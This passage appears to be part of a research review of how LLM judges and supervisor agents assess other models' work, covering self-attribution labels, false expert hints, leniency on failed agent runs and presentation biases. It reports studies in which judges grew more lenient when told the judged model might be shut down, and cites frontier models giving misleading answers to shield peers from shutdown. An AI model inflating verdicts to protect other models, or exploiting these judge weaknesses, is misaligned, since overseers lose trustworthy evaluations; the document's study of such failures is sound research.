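Khullar and colleagues also told judges directly who had written the work, instead of implying it through position in a conversation. They showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and said that the model itself had written the patch, said that another model had, or named no author. Each judge's average risk ratings under these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. This suggests that telling a supervisor "you wrote this" would not do much harm.

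*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by researchers at the Korean university KAIST, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its judges assessed selections of story elements rather than written stories. Ten models each received the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings or styles, and picked the 20 they found most useful for a story, repeating this 30 times. Because all the models chose from the same sentences, a selection carries no trace of a model's writing style, though it does reveal something about the model's taste. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

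The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing who had made them. Before any adjustment, several models seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best. Two models clearly did the opposite. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than the others, and a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 lower.

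To separate taste from favouritism, the KAIST researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to almost zero (0.003) when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost everything one of two adjacent scores. When they kept all ten judges and let each have its own degree of self-preference, they also found none on average, but the judges differed widely. Some may favour themselves while others do the reverse, so the average doesn't rule out self-preference in any particular model.

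In the second experiment, the researchers assembled 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one from another model, which the judge had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times with a label calling it the judge's own and three times with a label attributing it to another language model, so half of the labels were false. No label named a specific model, so a model's reputation could not influence the score.

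The label raised or lowered the score and the real author made no difference. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 if that was true and 4.91 if it was false. With the other label, the averages were 4.48 if it was true and 4.50 if it was false. All ten judges scored work higher under the "own" label, by 0.43 points on average, but they got there in different ways, as a comparison with their scores for unlabelled work shows:

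| Judge | Change when labelled as its own | Change when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for most supervisors, because they are told that someone else did the work. Eight of the ten judges became stricter when told that a selection came from another language model. A supervisor with this bias would reject somewhat more good work than a judge that was told nothing about the author.

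This result conflicts with the finding that stated authorship hardly matters partly because the researchers differ on what counts as a small effect. The KAIST effect of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is equivalent to about 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Khullar and colleagues treated differences of up to half a point as minor because the effect of placing the work in the model's own turn was much larger. The KAIST researchers had 4,800 scores, enough to detect far smaller shifts. When they repeated their experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the label moved the overall score by only 0.2 points. An effect of that size could be present in Khullar and colleagues' data and still fit their description of the differences as minor.

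Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the rest. Whether 20 story elements would make an original story is a matter of taste, so an unsure judge has little besides the label to go on, whereas the security of a patch depends on what the code does. The research proposals suggest that the criterion matters too. The "own" label raised their scores for novelty and excitement, lowered their score for feasibility, and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. A label having no effect on security ratings would be consistent with these results. The mixed results Panickssery and colleagues got from false labels on news summaries also fit this explanation.

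The wording of the labels seems a less likely cause, because both groups plainly stated that the judge or another model was the author. Most of the KAIST judges are newer than those of Khullar and colleagues, so the results could differ because of a real change between model generations. Settling this would take one experiment that uses the same judges throughout and varies both labels and turns over work that has a correct verdict. The KAIST researchers name the lack of work with a correct verdict as a limitation of their study. Until that experiment is done, the safest reading is that labels have a small, task-dependent effect that can decide a verdict only when the work is close to the pass mark.

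### Consequences for the model being judged

A judge may also learn what its verdict will be used for. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what low or high scores would mean for the model that wrote the answers. Three open models labeled each of 1,520 answers, which ranged from harmless to openly dangerous, as safe or unsafe. The neutral system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) only called the judge a helpful assistant. The other versions added that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that they would be shut down permanently, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of people.

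The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The share of subtly harmful answers it labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions, though one would expect that prompt to make a judge more careful. The changes were generally largest for borderline answers like these and smaller for answers that were obviously safe or dangerous.

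Gupta and colleagues summarise their results on two of their three question sets in 72 comparisons, one for each combination of judge, type of answer, consequence and question set. They report that the judge was more lenient or unchanged in 58 of them, but their full tables show 56 (46 more lenient and 10 unchanged), with the judge stricter in the other 16. Lenient shifts therefore outnumber strict ones by almost three to one. However, the 72 comparisons aren't independent, because each neutral result is the baseline for three of them. The reported significance (p < 0.001) is therefore overstated.

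The average also combines very different results from the two sets of questions. The share of answers labelled unsafe fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, but by only 0.5 points on WildGuard, which contains prompts like those real users send. On WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter on all four types of answer when the prompt mentioned release to millions, as Gupta and colleagues had originally predicted.

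Some of the leniency was an improvement. Qwen2.5-72B had wrongly labelled 10% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe, and this fell to 7.3% when it was told of any of the three consequences. But it also missed more of the subtly harmful answers. The apparent sympathy for the model under review may be a general shift towards "safe", which any announcement that this is an important safety evaluation might have caused. The experiment can't distinguish the two because it had no version with an added sentence about something unrelated.

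Gupta and colleagues report that the effect does not appear in the judge's reasoning. They searched the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its verdicts for words that would show awareness of the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. This is hard to believe, because the search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which one would expect to come up now and then in thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and similar subjects, whatever the prompt. Perhaps the search failed or the reasoning was incomplete. Either way, the result shouldn't persuade anyone that reading a judge's reasoning is useless.

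The bias is therefore plausible but small, and the evidence comes from three open models, none among the strongest of 2026. In a higher-stakes setting, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight leading models sometimes gave misleading answers to keep another model from being shut down. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores as one form this protection can take.

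### Somebody else's verdict

The judges in the experiments so far could only read. A judge with tools can open the files and query the database itself, so it should have less reason to rely on what it is told. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with four judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-oss-120B. The judges assessed about 980 runs in which agents had worked on databases, files, web research, command-line tasks and software bugs. Each task had a checker that established whether the run had succeeded.

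A judge first assessed each run three times without a hint, and the majority decided its verdict. It then repeated this with a sentence added to the system prompt, saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and was confident that some requirements remained unmet or, in the opposite version, that the agent had met them all. The hint always contradicted the judge's original verdict. Because each verdict was based on three assessments, random variation is unlikely to explain most of the changes. Brown and colleagues then counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

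On average across all judges and datasets, 31% did. A much weaker hint, in which an unnamed reader says they only skimmed the run and think the agent might not have finished, still reversed 11%.

For example, in one run an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the hint, the judge queried the database, found all 200 records and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the hint, it ran similar queries and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but rejected the run in deference to the expert, with a confidence of 0.7. Brown and colleagues had three language models classify the reversals. In 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's, they found this same pattern, in which the judge finds the right answer and then gives it up. The two open models more often stopped looking too early or invented a reason to change their verdicts. This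 classification also depends on language model judges, one of which was Opus.

#### Hints of failure and hints of success

For a supervisor it matters which way the hint points. A false hint of failure lowers success recall, because the judge rejects good work that it would have accepted. A false hint of success lowers fail recall. Brown and colleagues measured both, in each case as a share of the verdicts that had been correct without the hint:

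| Tasks | Good runs rejected after a hint of failure | Failed runs accepted after a hint of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases (AJ-Bench) | 61% | 34% |
| Files (AJ-Bench) | 50% | 18% |
| Web research (AJ-Bench) | 53% | 14% |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 28% | 5% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, hints of failure misled the judges into rejecting good work more than hints of success misled them into accepting bad work, which is the opposite of what "leniency" would suggest. Excluding SWE-bench Verified, the pattern holds for each of the four judges separately. Opus, for instance, wrongly rejected 55% of good runs after a hint of failure and wrongly accepted 24% of failed runs after a hint of success.

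The wording of the hints may contribute to this. One version claims that *some* requirements are unmet, and the other that *all* of them are met. To agree with the first, a judge needs to find only one fault, and most work has something a reviewer could object to. In one of the reversed verdicts, the judge rejected a web research answer because a footnote mentioned a Wikipedia page without including the link. Without the hint, the judge had noticed the same footnote but considered it good enough. To agree with the second version, a judge has to excuse every fault it knows about.

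SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for quality, is the exception. On this benchmark, a hint of success led the judges to accept 36% of the failed runs that they had correctly rejected, while a hint of failure led them to reject only 21% of the good runs. Brown and colleagues suspect that this popular benchmark may have been in the judges' training data. They also point out that the records of these runs include passing tests that the agent ran itself, and that a hint of failure may not easily outweigh this evidence. Passing tests could also explain why the hint of success had a larger effect. A failed run on this benchmark often looks like a good one, with a sensible patch and passing tests, and fails only the hidden tests. Judges probably reject such runs with some uncertainty, so an expert's approval may be enough to change the verdict.

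This exception matters more than one result in five usually would, because fixing software is a common job for worker agents and accounts for about half of the runs in the study. Workers are also likely to report a failed run as finished when its record contains passing tests.

Sonnet was also the agent in the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified runs, so there it was judging its own model's work. Brown and colleagues note that it gave up fewer correct verdicts than Opus on these runs, but it did so on the other three datasets too, so this is weak evidence of self-preference. Sonnet's wrong verdicts are more suggestive. A hint in the right direction corrected 73 of its 103 mistakes on other agents' runs, but only 8 of 144 on its own model's runs. No other judge showed nearly as large a difference. Sonnet may have been favoring its own model's work, or it may be more certain of its verdicts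 when the task involves code.

#### What makes a hint persuasive

In a separate test, Sonnet read failed runs and ticked which errors from a fixed list had occurred. Brown and colleagues then added hints claiming that all the errors were present, and measured the share of previously unticked errors that Sonnet now ticked. The share was 80% when the claim came from a domain expert, 62% when it had no stated source, 54% when it came from an automatic checker, and 38% when it came from an earlier language model judge. Sonnet also ticked more errors when the checker's claim was worded more confidently, with 62% for "definitely" and 22% for "possibly". Asking Sonnet to verify the errors had a weak effect compared with asserting that they were there.

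The hint influenced the judge most when Brown and colleagues put it in the system prompt or in a final message from the user, and about half as much when they inserted it as a line in the middle of the agent's trajectory.

A judge that is right about 75% of the time has good reason to listen to an expert who has examined the work carefully. The experiment doesn't show that judges should ignore other people's opinions, because it made its hints look trustworthy and measured the damage when they were false. Hints that contradicted the judge also corrected some of its mistakes. When Brown and colleagues counted both the corrections and the damage, Sonnet's accuracy was 75.1%, almost the same as its 74.7% without hints. Opus listened to the hints more, which lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 62.3%. Deferring to an expert is harder to defend when the judge has already counted the 200 records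 and has no doubt left for the expert to resolve.

### Reports that arrive as tool results

A supervisor agent often starts a worker by calling a tool, as it would to run a search or open a file. The worker's report comes back as the tool's result, which is neither a user's message nor the supervisor's own turn. None of the studies described here reports testing this placement. Khullar and colleagues compared the user's turn with the model's own. The KAIST researchers put their labels in a request to score a single selection, and Gupta and colleagues changed only the system prompt. Brown and colleagues tried the system prompt, a user's message and a line in the agent's trajectory.

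It isn't clear from their findings how a supervisor would judge a worker's report that arrives as a tool result. The report isn't in the supervisor's own turn, which should keep self-attribution bias low, even if the worker is a copy of the same model. The KAIST label results suggest the supervisor would be slightly stricter towards another model's work. But most tool results a supervisor receives are factual, such as file contents or test output. A worker's claim that all tests pass would look much like the test output itself, and the supervisor might trust it just as much. Brown and colleagues found that assertions persuade when they are confident, and work reports contain many confident assertions.

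A simple experiment could test whether the format of a worker's report changes which runs a judge approves. The judge would evaluate a set of runs with known outcomes, seeing the same report as a tool result in one version and as a user's message in the other. Researchers would then compare success recall and fail recall between the two versions.

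## Tests on answers and code whose correctness is known

A judge that favours no particular model can still approve bad work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens by having models judge feedback on programming homework.

One study used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. A language model received the assignment, the student's program and the test cases, and returned a corrected program with comments on individual lines. Human experts marked a comment as invalid if it suggested a wrong change or referred to code that the student hadn't written. Comments that only suggested tidier code or explained what a line does counted as valid. The experts labelled almost 6,000 comments by six models, and 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

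Fourteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the comments. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (success recall) but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (fail recall).

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting more of the invalid comments (53.5%) and accepting fewer of the valid ones (83.8%) than any other judge. Because few comments were invalid, its accuracy works out to 81.5%, compared with 90.6% for a judge that accepts 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones.

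The judges also tended to miss the same mistakes. All fourteen missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. If each judge had independently caught a fifth of the invalid comments, all fourteen would have missed only about 4%. Annotators may have mislabeled some valid comments as invalid, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Jain and colleagues then tested vetoes and statistical corrections that compensate for the judges' leniency.

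The judges had to list the student's mistakes and analyse each comment before classifying it, so haste doesn't explain their leniency. The prompt may have contributed. Although it warned that the comments might be invalid, it attributed them to a teaching assistant, and the part of its worked example that the paper prints shows the assistant being right. Every student program was also broken, so any comment pointing out a fault was plausible from the start.

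Not all the errors were lenient. Jain and colleagues also used each judge to estimate the share of a model's comments that were valid. The largest error by any single judge was an estimate of 75.2% for Qwen Coder Plus, below the 92.8% that the experts had found.

### A judge that says yes when in doubt

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to show how a judge can have both high success recall and low fail recall. The judges in the study graded answers to 400 trivia questions as "correct" or "incorrect" by comparing them with reference answers. The model assumes that a judge applies the grading criteria properly with probability $P_c$. Otherwise, the judge replies "correct" with probability $P_+$, whether or not the answer is right.

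A right answer can therefore pass in two ways, because the judge recognised it or because the judge said yes by default. A wrong answer can likewise fail because the judge recognised it or because the judge happened to say no:

$$\text{success recall} = P_c + (1-P_c)\,P_+$$

$$\text{fail recall} = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

$$P_c = \text{success recall} + \text{fail recall} - 1, \qquad P_+ = \frac{1-\text{fail recall}}{1-P_c}$$

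so $P_c$ is the same number as Youden's *J*, which measures how much a judge shrinks the gap between two workers.

A judge of student feedback with a success recall of 96% and a fail recall of 25% has a $P_c$ of 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, the share of comments it properly assesses. Its $P_+$, the share of the remaining comments it accepts by default, is 0.75 / 0.79, or about 0.95. Given 100 valid comments, it accepts the 21 it properly assesses and 75 of the other 79, which makes 96. Given 100 invalid comments, it rejects the 21 it properly assesses but still accepts 75 of the other 79, so it rejects only 25. Most of its success recall therefore comes from accepting comments it can't properly assess.

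The table applies the equations to four judges. It calculates the trivia judges' recalls from the published values of $P_c$ and $P_+$, and calculates $P_c$ and $P_+$ for the judges of student feedback from their recalls.

| Judge | Work | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Success recall | Fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Trivia answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia answers | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% |
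| Judge in the example | Student feedback | 0.21 | 0.95 | 96% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Student feedback | 0.37 | 0.74 | 84% | 54% |

When Llama 3 70B cannot tell whether an answer is correct, it outputs yes almost as often as the judge in the example, but this rarely happens because it has a reference answer to compare with. If $P_+$ stays at 0.95 while $P_c$ falls from 0.87 to 0.21, success recall drops only from 99% to 96%, but fail recall drops from 88% to 25%. A developer who tests a judge on easy work could therefore miss the problem, and on harder work would see it only by checking the judge's verdicts on failed work.

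Thakur and colleagues estimated $P_+$ for eleven language model judges. It was well above 0.5 for ten of them, and as high as 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, which also accepted many dummy answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". The estimate for JudgeLM-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, was 0.19, but this doesn't fit the scores in the same paper. It implies that JudgeLM passed about 53% of the answers, whereas it actually passed about 75%, more than the 70% that human annotators passed. For six of the other judges, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, the pass rate implied by $P_+$ is within about a percentage point of the actual rate, so JudgeLM was probably not strict.

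The model has two adjustable probabilities and could fit almost any pair of recalls, so its good fit to these two isn't evidence for it. Its assumption that a judge in doubt ignores what is wrong with the answer also looks false. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of incomplete answers, such as "December" when the right answer was December 20. The annotators' guidelines required them to mark incomplete answers as wrong, but the judges' standard prompt didn't mention this. Some of the apparent leniency was therefore a disagreement about what counts as correct, which a supervisor could reduce by stating the requirement.

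### Length, tone, citations and formatting

If a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, its presentation may decide the verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench to measure this. They took pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Another model then rewrote the answers so that the worse one gained an attractive feature, such as length or a citation, and the better one lost it. For some of the twelve biases, they changed the order of the answers or the surrounding prompt instead. The measure is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that became wrong. These are the results (in percent) for five of the eighteen judges:

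| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | All twelve biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 10.2 |

Models fine-tuned for judging did worse than all of these general models except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prometheus-7B, for example, gave up 68.4% of its correct choices when the worse answer sounded more confident.

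The percentages overstate how much accuracy the better judges lost, because many verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct choices but corrected 291 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to about 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and corrected 118, so its accuracy fell from 69.1% to about 48%. Zhou and colleagues found that the excess of losses over corrections was statistically significant for both judges, although it was small for Claude.

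The length results need particular caution because shortening a good answer can remove something useful and lengthening a bad one can add something useful. A judge that changes its verdict in such a case is right to do so. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reassess the rewritten pairs and discarding those where its choice no longer matched the human one. This left only 291 of the 500 length pairs. The filter is itself a language model judge, so it could have kept some spoiled pairs and discarded some good ones.

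The judges in the table are also from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues found that 2026 judges penalize padding but are at least as susceptible to citations and emotional tone as earlier judges, so length may no longer be the main concern. JudgeBiasBench also asks judges to compare pairs of answers. Tripathi and colleagues' rewrites changed far fewer verdicts when judges scored each answer separately, so the effect is probably smaller when a judge decides whether to approve a single answer.

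#### Notes attached to code

Tests can establish whether code is correct, which leaves less room for opinion. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used 5,352 pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark in which each pair has one correct answer and one wrong one. The tasks were writing code, repairing code and writing tests. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model from OpenAI.

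Zhao and colleagues left the code unchanged and added a note to the prompt that described the two answers. One note, for example, called the first answer a refined revision and the second the original draft. If a note makes the judge favour the first answer, accuracy should rise when that answer is right and fall when it is wrong. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on code repair:

| Description of the first answer | First answer is right | Second answer is right |
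|---|---|---|
| No note | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Refined revision | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 83.6% | 73.8% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 69.2% | 81.3% |
| Rich formatting and engaging trivia | 68.3% | 80.9% |

The judge was more likely to choose an answer described as refined, confident or in line with expert advice, and less likely to choose one described as long or richly formatted. The GPT model's largest change was probably also a shift away from the described answer. Its accuracy on test-writing tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the first answer carried the note about formatting and trivia, and Zhao and colleagues report that they ran this judge only with the correct answer first. This doesn't contradict JudgeBiasBench, because a judge told that an answer is full of trivia may well react differently from one that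 simply reads a nicely formatted answer.

The notes influenced the judge most when it was least able to assess the code. On easy repairs, the "refined revision" note changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 3 points at most. On hard ones, it raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.6% when it favoured the right answer and lowered it from 54.5% to 36.7% when it favoured the wrong one. This resembles the trivia model, with the note in place of the default yes.

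The exact figures for Qwen3-4B are uncertain, however. Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs. If the judge answered different questions under different notes, that could account for some of the differences in accuracy.

### Tidy code that fails when it runs

The notes in that experiment only described the code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports cases in which the code itself looked good but had serious defects. The judges came from one family of 2026 frontier models, which the paper doesn't name, and scored software repositories from 1 to 5.

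One repository contained a service that kept reserving memory without releasing it, so it would eventually crash under heavy use. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style and naming, while a human expert gave it 1. In another repository, an interface component kept listening for events after the program had removed it from the screen. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2. A third repository contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive, so it had noticed the relevant code and understood what it did, but treated a fault as a strength.

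Wahi chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. An accident in the same project gives broader evidence. An automatic optimiser deleted the judge's scoring instructions, the judge stopped returning usable scores, and the software replaced every missing score with a 3. Although scoring everything 3 is useless, the average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because the original judge had given too many 4s and 5s.

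These reference scores are weak, though. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a language model adjusted to match their scores labelled the rest. It is also unclear whether the tidy style caused the high scores, since Wahi didn't test untidy versions of the same code. The judge may have missed the defects regardless of style. Separating these explanations would require tidy and untidy versions of each program with the same defect.

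### Correct work that judges reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite tendency. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks. Five models then read the task description and one program, and judged whether the program met the requirement without running it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

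The judges frequently rejected correct programs. Jin and Chen compared three prompts to see whether the form of the question mattered:

- *Verdict only.* The judge answers yes or no.
- *Verdict and explanation.* It answers yes or no and then briefly explains why.
- *Verdict, explanation and fix.* It answers yes or no and, if the answer is no, explains the fault and corrects the program.

Jin and Chen report that judges made more errors with the longer prompts, which ask for explanations and corrections. They suggest that these requests encourage judges to look for faults until they find one, even in correct code. The verdict comes before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have influenced it, unless the model also reasons before answering. The request to describe and repair any fault seems to be enough to change the judge's decision.

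Some of these rejections may be reasonable. A short description might not specify what a program should do with an empty list, and a judge that assumes the program must handle this case will reject one that the benchmark counts as correct. That judge would be applying a stricter standard than the benchmark, whereas the judges in the trivia experiment applied a looser standard than the annotators. Jin and Chen also warn that the same reviewer can wrongly reject correct programs and still accept dangerous ones.

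Wahi's judges scored code too generously, but they were also sometimes too strict on tasks where they had a specific reference to compare with. In a contract review, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. In another case, the agent reached the right conclusion about a clause, but the judge failed it because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

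### What tips a judge towards acceptance or rejection

Accepting a comment on a student's program usually means agreeing that the program has a fault, whereas accepting a program means finding no fault in it. A judge that too readily believes code is faulty would therefore accept invalid comments and reject correct programs. This could explain why the judges of student feedback seem lenient and the code reviewers seem strict, even if language models have no general tendency to say yes. It would also fit Brown and colleagues' finding that false hints of failure usually influenced judges more than false hints of success.

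Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An experimenter could show the same judges correct programs, with and without false criticism, and see whether the judges that reject the programs also accept the criticism. The explanation can't be complete, since it doesn't account for the generous scores for defective repositories or the incomplete trivia answers that passed. It is still a reason not to apply the 25% fail recall directly to supervisors. A work report usually claims success, so a supervisor that is too ready to find fault would reject it.

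The effect of explanations also depends on what the judge has to explain. Jain and colleagues required an analysis before each verdict, and their judges remained lenient. Jin and Chen asked for an explanation after the verdict, and their judges rejected more correct code. Wahi found that putting the explanation before the score, with no other change to the instructions, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. This added only five matches among 54 repositories, and the total was just three higher than with the original instructions. These results don't show that explanations generally make judges stricter or more accurate. Asking a judge to list faults probably pushes it towards rejection, but asking it to justify a score doesn't necessarily do so.

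The share of bad work is a less likely cause. Half of Jin and Chen's programs were buggy, compared with about 8% of the student feedback, but this share doesn't affect either recall as long as the judge assesses each item separately and the items are equally difficult. It does affect which mistake is more common. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of good work and rejects 54% of bad work, roughly like Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 80 of 1,000 items are bad, it wrongly rejects about 147 and wrongly accepts about 37, so its users will mostly complain that it is too strict. If 500 are bad, it wrongly rejects 80 and wrongly accepts 230, so it will look too lenient.

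## Tests on records of agents at work

Researchers also give judges the trajectories of finished agent runs and compare the verdicts with ground truth. This shows how a judge handles a long run that ends with the agent announcing that it is done, which tests on homework comments and short programs can't show. Most judges were lenient, and many of the older and smaller ones accepted a large share of the failed runs. The best judges were close to even-handed on ordinary runs, but they too accepted many failed runs that looked successful.

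### How many failed runs judges accept

Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on the 1,019 runs in their benchmark, OSReward. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models had worked on websites, Windows and Ubuntu desktops and Android phones, taking up to 100 steps per run. People judged 440 of the runs successes and 579 failures. They found the runs hard to judge too, and any two annotators gave the same verdict 83.3% of the time before senior reviewers settled disagreements. Most of the 284 runs in the hard subset are ones the annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of the subset are failures.

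| Judge | Success recall, all runs | Fail recall, all runs | Success recall, hard runs | Fail recall, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |

Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on both sets. Over all runs, it accepted about 64 failures and rejected about 39 successes. GPT-4o accepted about 179 failures and rejected about 14 successes, while GPT-5.2 accepted about 45 failures and rejected about 119 successes.

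GPT-5.2 is much stricter than GPT-4o, but it is no better at telling good runs from bad ones. Youden's *J* is success recall plus fail recall minus one, and a value of zero means that the verdicts carry no information. Both models have a *J* of about 0.65 on the full set and about 0.08 on the hard one. Under the simple model from the trivia experiment, both judges properly assess about 8% of the hard runs, and of the remaining runs, GPT-4o accepts 90% and GPT-5.2 accepts 25%. Opus has a *J* of 0.80 on the full set and 0.40 on the hard one, so it tells good runs from bad ones better than either GPT model.

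Of the 27 judges, 23 were lenient, meaning they accepted a larger share of the failed runs than they rejected of the good ones. On average, the judges accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the good ones. The four strict judges were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku rejected 19% of the good runs and accepted 13% of the failed ones. Its result matters in practice because Claude Code by default uses a Haiku model to decide whether a user's goal has been met.

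Fail recall is low on the hard subset partly because of how the subset was made. Sun and colleagues looked for failed runs whose records read like those of completed tasks, and deliberately raised the share of failures. Supervisors would normally see a smaller share of such failures, but they will still see some, and a cheap judge can look adequate until then. Gemini 3 Flash judged the full set for about $2, compared with $86 for Opus, and was almost as accurate (87.0% and 89.7%). On the hard runs, however, its fail recall was 44.4%, compared with 69.7% for Opus.

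Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had already found this leniency in older judges and named it *agreement bias*. They collected about 1,300 runs by an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that worked on websites and by UI-TARS-1.5, which operated a desktop computer. They used the benchmarks' own scripts to determine which runs had succeeded, after correcting mistakes in the scripts for the web tasks. All 14 judge configurations accepted a larger share of the successful runs than they rejected of the failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 94% of the successful runs but rejected only 55% of the failed ones. For GPT-5, the most accurate of these judges, the figures were 86% and 78%.

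Self-preference can't explain agreement bias, because neither agent ran on a GPT model and the GPT judges were lenient too.

The answers available to the judges also affected how many failures they caught. The judges normally chose between success, partial success and failure, and a partial success counted as a rejection. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could only answer success or failure, its fail recall on the web tasks fell from 47% to 36%, while its success recall stayed at 90%. On the desktop tasks, its fail recall fell by 2 points. A supervisor that has to approve or reject might catch more failures if its judge had a middle option.

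Andrade and colleagues also tried a judge on a simulated robot that had to fit an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a wrench on it. Every 20 time steps, the judge assessed whether the robot was on track, and the robot replanned its movements if it wasn't. The robot completed at least one of the two steps in 78% of attempts with the judge and 68% without it, but completed both in 16% with the judge and 24% without it. The researchers attribute the drop in full successes to agreement bias, since the robot doesn't replan if the judge approves a half-finished task. But with 50 attempts in each condition, full successes fell from 12 to 8, which could easily be chance.

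*AgentRewardBench* had experts label 1,302 web runs by four agents. None of its 12 judges had a *precision* above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. Precision also depends on how many of the runs were good, and most of these weren't, so this figure can't be compared directly with the OSReward results. For WebArena, one of the five collections of tasks, the published percentages are enough to calculate both recalls of a GPT-4o judge. Of about 310 runs, 119 had succeeded. The judge accepted 151 runs, 106 of them correctly, so its success recall was 89% and its fail recall 76%. GPT-4o was a little less lenient here than on OSReward.

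The same judge's leniency changed the ranking of the agents, putting the one based on its own model, GPT-4o, behind the one based on Qwen2.5-VL. By the experts' count, the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%. By the judge's count, the rates were 50.0% and 52.6%.

### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

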